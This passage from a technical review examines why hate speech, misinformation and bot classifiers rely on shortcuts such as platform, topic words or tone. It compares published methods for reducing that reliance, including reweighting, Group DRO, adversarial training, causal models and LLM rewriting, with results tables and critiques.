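On these tasks, the model scores five points lower when the test dataset is left out of its training data. GPT-5 mini, which is no longer close to the strongest models, did slightly better than this version trained on the other datasets, although the researchers gave it no hate speech training.

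HatEval is the only dataset where including its own training tweets gave a lower score than prompting the same model without any. This could happen if those tweets contain shortcuts that the test tweets lack, or if the training and test sets differ in their labels or in the share of hateful tweets.

Edman and colleagues write that BERT-type models can't generalise to new tasks in this way. They didn't run any encoders on the left-out datasets, so their study offers no direct evidence for this claim. The comparison in *xList-Hate* supports the weaker claim that encoders transfer less well.

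### What a prompted model brings with it

A prompted model applies its own definition of a label, which may differ from the dataset's. In one HatEval task, a tweet counts as "targeted" only if it attacks an individual, while HASOC also counts attacks on groups. The version of Qwen3-4B trained without HatEval scored 29.3 on that dataset's finer questions, including this one, and the version trained with it scored 80.0. Much of this 50-point difference must come from learning the dataset's rules, which is what a builder who uses those rules wants. For a model that is only prompted, the obvious remedy is to put the definition in the prompt. For a model trained on many datasets, Edman and colleagues warn that a fixed definition in the prompt would give the model a new cue, because it would reveal which dataset a post came from.

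The other concern is contamination, where a model's training data includes the test data. Edman and colleagues distinguish two forms. In text contamination, the pretraining data includes the posts without their labels. They consider this highly likely for most of their datasets, which come from public social media. It could help a model recognise where a post came from, but not how the source relates to the class. In text-label contamination, the training data includes the labels too, so the model could have memorised the answers or learned the dataset's shortcuts before being prompted. Edman and colleagues are confident that one of their nine test sets is free of text-label contamination, because its labels are not freely available online.

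Edman and colleagues argue that contamination doesn't affect most of their conclusions because they compared versions of the same base model. This is reasonable for the ranking of the versions, but contamination could still raise all the scores, since the model may already have seen a dataset that was left out of the fine-tuning. They didn't measure contamination. A builder can look for it by giving the model the first half of each test post and counting how often it reproduces the rest word for word. Frequent success would prove text contamination, but failure wouldn't rule it out. Posts written after the model's training ended remain the safer test, and labelling them also lets the builder apply the right definition.

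### Confidence is no warning

One might hope that a classifier using a shortcut would at least be unsure of itself. A classifier is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.8. The usual measure sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. ECE stands for expected calibration error.

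In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz fine-tuned five transformers on eight datasets and counted the predictions that depended on words strongly associated, statistically, with the predicted class. On AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, all five models had an expected calibration error of only 0.01, although between 92% and 97% of their predictions depended on such words. A model can therefore have low calibration error and still rely on these words. But the method counts "awesome" in a positive review as a shortcut, and most of the words it flags may be genuine evidence.

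Their broader claim, that better calibrated models rely more on shortcuts, is doubtful. On a hate speech dataset, the share of such predictions was about as high, at 92% to 95%, but the ECE of 0.36 to 0.48 indicated poor calibration. The high ECE values for two-class tasks also look suspicious. On film reviews, DeBERTa had an F1 of about 95 and an ECE of 0.47, which would mean a confidence near 50% on almost every correct answer. More likely, the calculation used the probability of the positive class even when the model predicted the negative one.

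The four-feature example avoids this difficulty. The classifier with the cue is perfectly calibrated on its own dataset, where its average confidence and its accuracy are both 96.8%. Where the cue is uninformative, its accuracy drops to 75.2%, but its average confidence drops only to 89.5%. The planted-cue studies found the same problem in trained models, and in both Wan and colleagues' and Zheng and colleagues' experiments, confidence sometimes rose as accuracy fell.

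Suppose a platform sends human moderators every post where the classifier's confidence is below 80%. In the four-feature example with an uninformative cue, these are the posts where all three content features agree and the cue contradicts them. They make up 26% of all posts, and the classifier gets nearly all of them right, so the moderators would see fewer than 2% of its errors.

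## Reducing a classifier's dependence on shortcuts

A builder can reduce a classifier's dependence on a shortcut by changing the training posts, the training objective or the wording of the texts, or by retraining the classifier after release. Changing the posts takes the most labelling, but the other methods depend more on correctly guessing what the shortcut is.

### Collecting the missing posts

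The most direct fix is to collect the posts the dataset lacks, such as abusive posts from the platform that supplied the harmless ones and harmless posts from the platform that supplied the abusive ones. The balance doesn't have to be perfect. In the four-feature example, the platform cue matches the class in 9,500 of 10,000 posts. If the builder adds 2,000 posts whose cue matches the opposite class, the cue is right in 79% of posts and its weight falls from 2.94 to 1.34. That is just below the 1.39 of a single content feature, so the cue can no longer outweigh a majority of the content features. Accuracy rises from 75.2% to 89.6% where the cue is uninformative, and falls from 96.8% to 89.6% on posts like the original ones. Adding 2,000 posts collected in the original way would not change the cue's weight or either accuracy.

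The same approach works for topics and periods. The main cost is reading enough posts to find the rare class in a new place.

Shortcuts based on a topic word are easier to repair, because the posts missing from the corpus are usually harmless. Suppose again that a word occurs in 200 tweets, 190 of them abusive, in a corpus where 35.3% of tweets are abusive. Adding 338 harmless tweets with the word brings its share of abusive tweets down to the corpus average. Wiegand and colleagues read new tweets about football and sport and found that at most 5% were abusive. At that rate, an annotator would need to read only about 360 tweets to find 338 harmless ones. The added tweets should come from the same months as the corpus, or their dates will become a new cue.

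Deleting shortcut words requires no new posts, but someone has to decide which words to delete. Wang and Culotta trained a second classifier to choose them, using 200 to 300 words that people had labelled as spurious or genuine. For each word, they searched for sentences with a similar context but a different word in its place. In one pair of film review sentences, the one with "refreshing" was praise and the one with "rare" was criticism. In another pair, replacing "spielberg" with "kevin" made no difference to the sentiment. The word classifier had a ROC-AUC of 0.66 to 0.82, so a person still needs to check its list. Deletion also helps little when many words carry the same information, as on ISOT. Deleting the comments about editing from the Wikipedia data gained only a few points.

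A limit on posts per author weakens the cues that come from prolific accounts. When Chaudhry and Lease split two datasets by author, scores fell much less on Arango and colleagues' dataset, which has such a limit, than on the Waseem and Hovy corpus. The smaller drop can't be attributed to the limit alone, because Arango and colleagues also added hateful tweets from elsewhere. They needed the extra tweets because a limit leaves almost no racist tweets in a corpus where one account wrote nearly all of them.

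### Why pooling datasets can fail

Pooling several datasets adds variety without new labelling and can help a classifier generalise. After training on many hate speech datasets, Edman and colleagues' model scored about six points higher on datasets left out of training than it did when only prompted. But pooling creates a new shortcut if the proportion of each class differs between datasets.

The datasets in *Causality Guided Disentanglement for Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection* (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) show how strong a shortcut the platform can be. Of 11,093 posts from the social network Gab, 75.5% are hateful, compared with 26.5% of 9,055 posts from Twitter. The odds that a post is hateful are therefore 8.5 times as high for Gab as for Twitter in these data. Sheth and colleagues trained on one platform at a time. If a builder pooled the two datasets, labelling every Gab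 post hateful and every tweet harmless would be right 74.6% of the time, compared with 53.5% for labelling every post hateful.

The builder can discard posts until both sources have equal numbers of each class, but this would throw away about half of the pool. Weighting keeps every post. Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, derive a loss in which a post with label y and cue s has a weight proportional to

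1 / P(s | y).

When the cue is the source, a hateful post has a weight of 1.3 if it came from Gab and 4.5 if it came from Twitter. A harmless post has a weight of 3.4 if it came from Gab and 1.4 if it came from Twitter. Both sources then have the same weighted share of hateful posts, so the source alone no longer predicts the label.

Weights can't help when a source has only one class, as most sources did in Fomin's pool of prompts, because there are no examples of the other class to weight. They also don't reconcile different labelling rules. If one dataset's annotators count an insult as hateful and another's don't, the source still helps to predict that insult's label after weighting.

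### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a few exceptions to a shortcut have little influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) divides the training posts into groups by label and cue, and minimises the average loss of the group where the classifier does worst:

min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i).

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, g is a group of n_g posts, the sum runs over those posts, and ℓ is the loss on one post. In the four-feature example, the classifier with the cue has the lower average error, but the content-only vote has the lower worst-group error (10.4% against 48.8%).

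Zhou and Zhu compare several methods that use BERT on CivilComments, where the groups combine toxicity with whether a comment mentions an identity such as a gender or race:

| Training method | Group labels for training | Accuracy, all comments | Accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 92.6% | 57.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.9% | 69.9% |
| JTT | No | 91.1% | 69.3% |
| CCR | No | 90.0% | 70.7% |

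Group DRO raised the worst group's score by 12.5 points and lowered the overall score by 3.7. Most of the extra errors are probably harmless comments that the classifier now flags.

JTT trains a classifier in the ordinary way, then trains a second one that gives more weight to the posts the first got wrong. This works because the errors are often exceptions to the shortcut. In the four-feature example, posts with a misleading cue make up 5% of the dataset but 76% of the errors. Mislabelled posts cause trouble because they also look like errors and get extra weight.

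CCR, Zhou and Zhu's own method, estimates weights from the first classifier's errors and retrains only the last layer. It also removes that layer's inputs one at a time and favours those that the correct prediction depends on. Its lead over JTT is small, and Zhou and Zhu ran each of their own experiments once, so the ranking of the two methods is uncertain.

Methods like JTT still need some information about the shortcut. Chew and colleagues point out that these methods use a small set of examples without the shortcut to choose their settings. Choosing the settings by the in-dataset score instead would tend to favor ones that leave the shortcut in place.

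### Hiding the platform

Adversarial training tries to remove the platform from the numbers that represent a post. An encoder h turns the text x into these numbers, a classifier c predicts the label y from them, and a second predictor d tries to name the platform s. The objective is

min over h and c, max over d, of L(c(h(x)), y) − λ · L(d(h(x)), s),

where L is the average loss and λ sets the importance of hiding the platform. The platform predictor reduces its own loss, while training pushes the encoder towards representations that increase it. If this succeeds completely, the representation carries no information about the platform. The method requires a platform label for each training post, but no list of the words or habits that give the platform away.

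Making a classifier's input independent of the platform removes real signal when abuse is more common on one platform than another, because the classifier must then flag the same share of posts on each. If 75.5% of posts on one platform and 26.5% on another are hateful, and the two platforms contribute equal numbers of posts, at least (0.755 − 0.265)/2 = 24.5% of the decisions must be wrong, whatever share the classifier flags.

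Balancing the classes within each platform before training avoids this conflict. The builder can also give the platform predictor the label, so that the encoder has to remove only the platform differences between posts of the same class. This corresponds to Veitch and colleagues' condition for links that arise through selection. Training may still remove some genuine evidence. If hateful posts on one platform mostly attack women and those on another mostly attack ethnic minorities, training pushes the encoder to remove information about whom a post attacks.

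### Preserving what words meant before fine-tuning

Chew and colleagues propose a repair that needs neither platform labels nor a list of spurious words. They had found that fine-tuning moved neutral words close to insults in the model's representation, so they restricted how far the model could change. One version adds a penalty to the loss for changes in the model's weights:

loss = classification loss + λ · Σ (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²,

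where θ_i⁰ is a weight before fine-tuning and θ_i is the same weight now. A second version penalises changes in the representation of each token. The simplest freezes the language model and trains only the classification layer.

They tested these on Amazon reviews, where they had linked "book" to praise and "movie" to criticism, and on public comments, where they had linked "people" to toxicity. The robust test contains one of the linked words in every text, but without the artificial link to the label:

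| RoBERTa | Amazon, link kept | Amazon, robust | Comments, link kept | Comments, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% | 86.5% | 50.3% |
| Language model frozen | 89.5% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| Penalty on weight changes | 95.3% | 91.3% | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| Fine-tuned on data without the link | 94.8% | 95.6% | 85.2% | 82.2% |

The weight penalty restores most of the lost accuracy and lowers accuracy by less than two points where the link holds. The table doesn't show how hard it is to choose λ. Chew and colleagues searched values between 1 and 20,000 and found that accuracy on posts with the link generally trades off against accuracy on posts without it, so a developer needs some posts without the link to find a good value.

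The method is also less likely to stop a classifier from relying on a platform's style. In their tests of misinformation detectors, Wan and colleagues froze BERT and DeBERTa and trained only a small network on top, but the detectors still relied on a planted tone or level of vocabulary. A pretrained model already represents tone, so keeping its representations intact also keeps that cue available.

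### Causal methods for hate speech

Some researchers start from features that should indicate hate everywhere. *PEACE* (Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues, 2023) uses sentiment and aggression. Its classifier contains two frozen RoBERTa models, one already trained to recognise sentiment and the other aggression. A small network combines both models' attention values for every token in the post, and the result scales the token representations in a third RoBERTa model, which learns to detect hate.

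Sheth and colleagues (2024) designed CATCH to separate the target of hate from the rest of the post. They reasoned that the groups people attack vary by platform, while the basic properties of hate stay the same. An encoder splits each post's representation into one part that predicts the target, such as a race or religion, and another that predicts hate. A decoder reconstructs the text from both parts, but the hate classifier receives only the second. The method requires target labels for the training posts, which many datasets lack.

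Both studies trained on one dataset at a time and tested on all the datasets. The scores are average macro F1, with HateBERT as the comparison, a version of BERT trained further on Reddit messages from banned communities and then fine-tuned on each dataset.

| Classifier | PEACE study, same dataset | PEACE study, other datasets | CATCH study, same dataset | CATCH study, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
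| HateBERT | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| PEACE | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| CATCH | – | – | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The PEACE study reports gains of 3% to 6% over rival methods on datasets not used for training, depending on the training data. When the models were trained and tested on the same dataset, PEACE fell behind mainly on Gab, where it scored 0.76 and HateBERT scored 0.84. On unfamiliar datasets, PEACE led HateBERT by six points in its own study but by only about one point in the CATCH study, which used different datasets.

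It is also unclear how much of the gain is due to causality. Removing the two cues made PEACE's results 5% to 13% worse, so the extra models clearly helped. But the aggression model was trained on labelled posts for a task very similar to hate detection. Training an ordinary classifier on those posts as well would show whether the extra data alone explains the gain. Sentiment and aggression are also weak signs of hate when the wording is calm, and PEACE made more errors on Facebook comments that insinuated something offensive than on open calls for violence.

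CATCH had the best average on other platforms but did much worse on familiar data, scoring 0.86 when trained and tested on Reddit, compared with 0.98 for HateBERT. Part of that drop may come from losing shortcuts and part from losing real evidence, since whom a sentence targets can determine whether it is hateful. The study also gave GPT-4 a few examples from each platform, and it averaged 0.65, close to the 0.66 that CATCH averaged on platforms it was not trained on. GPT-4 is now an old model, so a builder should compare any such method with a current prompted model before adopting it.

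### Rewriting the texts

A language model can rewrite posts so that their style no longer predicts the label. Wan and colleagues had Llama 3 8B rewrite every text before both training and classification. The model paraphrased the text, summarised it without the details irrelevant to its truth, or made a named attribute neutral. The scores below are DeBERTa's average accuracies on 16 misinformation datasets with the planted cue reversed. For each cue, they include the best result from the three methods. Without a planted cue, DeBERTa scored 80.2%.

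| Planted cue | No repair | Best rewriting | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 19.2% | 45.4% | Summary |
| Tone | 6.7% | 52.5% | Paraphrase |
| Word choice | 6.4% | 56.9% | Paraphrase |
| Author's age | 74.6% | 72.2% | Neutral |

The largest relative improvement Wan and colleagues report, 838%, comes from one detector whose accuracy rose from 6.8% to 63.9%. The repaired DeBERTa is still far below 80.2%, and with the sentiment cue it is still wrong more often than right. Combining methods helped on one vaccine dataset, where making the sentiment neutral and then summarizing reached 69.2%, compared with 44.8% for neutral sentiment alone. The last row shows the downside when there is little to repair, since Llama 3 had largely failed to plant the author's age. Every new post must also be rewritten before the detector can classify it.

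Zheng and colleagues rewrote only the training data for their bot detectors. They gave a DeepSeek model each tweet, the cue to change and the account's label, and asked it to change as few words as possible. They then tried three ways of using the rewritten tweets: choosing a balanced mixture of original and rewritten tweets for each account, replacing the tweets of about half the accounts in each class, and fine-tuning RoBERTa on more than 200,000 pairs of tweets so that a tweet and its rewritten version have similar representations.

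Zheng and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 56%, which includes tests with the cue reversed. In one of these tests, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 41.5%, a relative gain of more than 700%, but the detector was still wrong most of the time. The tests where the cue was unrelated to the class better indicate performance on new data. In those tests, across 12 combinations of cue and dataset, the planted cue had lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by about 14 points, and fine-tuning on the pairs recovered about 7. The other two methods recovered about 6 each. A causal method included for comparison lowered accuracy in 8 of the 12 combinations.

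The prompt is a possible weakness because it contains the label and instructions to preserve the features of a bot or a human. The model may then add writing patterns it associates with bots, which would be a new cue. Repeating the experiment without the label in the prompt would test this. Wan and colleagues reduced that risk by applying the same rewriting instructions to true and false texts.

### Keeping up with later posts

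Retraining on recent posts is the usual remedy when training data ages. In Justen and colleagues' tests on newspaper comments, older training data lowered performance only slightly in January 2020 but a lot by March, so a fixed retraining schedule could easily have left an outdated classifier in use during the worst months. It makes sense to also check each month what share of the words in new posts don't appear in the training data, and to retrain early if that share jumps.

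New training data should include a random sample of posts the classifier didn't flag. If moderators label only flagged posts, the builder never learns about new kinds of abuse that the classifier misses. Retraining also doesn't remove a shortcut that the collection method keeps producing. For example, new posts from r/depression reflect the same forum habits as old ones.

Temporal adaptation is meant to update a classifier without new labels. In *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation*, Liu, Han and Huang (2026) first look for new documents for which the old classifier's predictions are uncertain, that lie far from the training documents in its representation, or that use terms rare in the old data. For each new document, they retrieve the three most similar old documents, which already have labels. They replace terms in the retrieved documents with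 synonyms from a specialist thesaurus or a language model, then train the classifier on the altered documents.

They tested this on professional documents, not social media posts. These are the macro F1 scores on later documents:

| Documents | Old classifier | Adapted without new labels | Trained on labelled new documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | 40.7 | 52.1 | 65.8 |
| European Union laws | 46.8 | 56.2 | 71.7 |
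| Computer science abstracts | 34.9 | 49.8 | 65.5 |

Adaptation recovered between 38% and 49% of the difference in scores between the old classifier and one trained on new labels. Four other adaptation methods were less effective, and in 6 of 12 comparisons they scored lower than the unadapted classifier. Social media would be a harder case, because slang has no official thesaurus and a new event has no old equivalent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't handle changes in what a label means. The method also reuses old labelled documents, so it can carry an old shortcut into the new training data.

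### Checking that a repair carries over

Most of these repairs require the builder to name the shortcut, label the groups or supply some data where the shortcut fails. Researchers in planted-cue studies can do this because they chose the cue. In a real dataset, a builder may remove the effect of sentiment but miss a platform's typical sign-off. Even a general repair can fail against a cue it wasn't designed for. When Wan and colleagues applied CATCH to misinformation, its average accuracy fell from 78.2% to between 15% and 17% once the planted sentiment, tone or word choice reversed. CATCH is poorly suited to this test, because false claims often have no target of hate to separate, but the result shows that a causal design gives no general protection.

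Choosing the best of many fixes by their scores on one shifted test set also exaggerates the gain. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good versions of a classifier, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of two points. The highest score will be almost four points too high on average, which is as large as many of the gains reported for hate speech detection.

A developer with posts from three platforms can train a classifier on the first, choose the method for reducing shortcut use and its settings on the second, and use the third only once, for the final score. They should also run the same final test on an ordinary classifier trained on the same posts, so that the difference between the two scores measures the effect of the method rather than the difficulty of the third platform.
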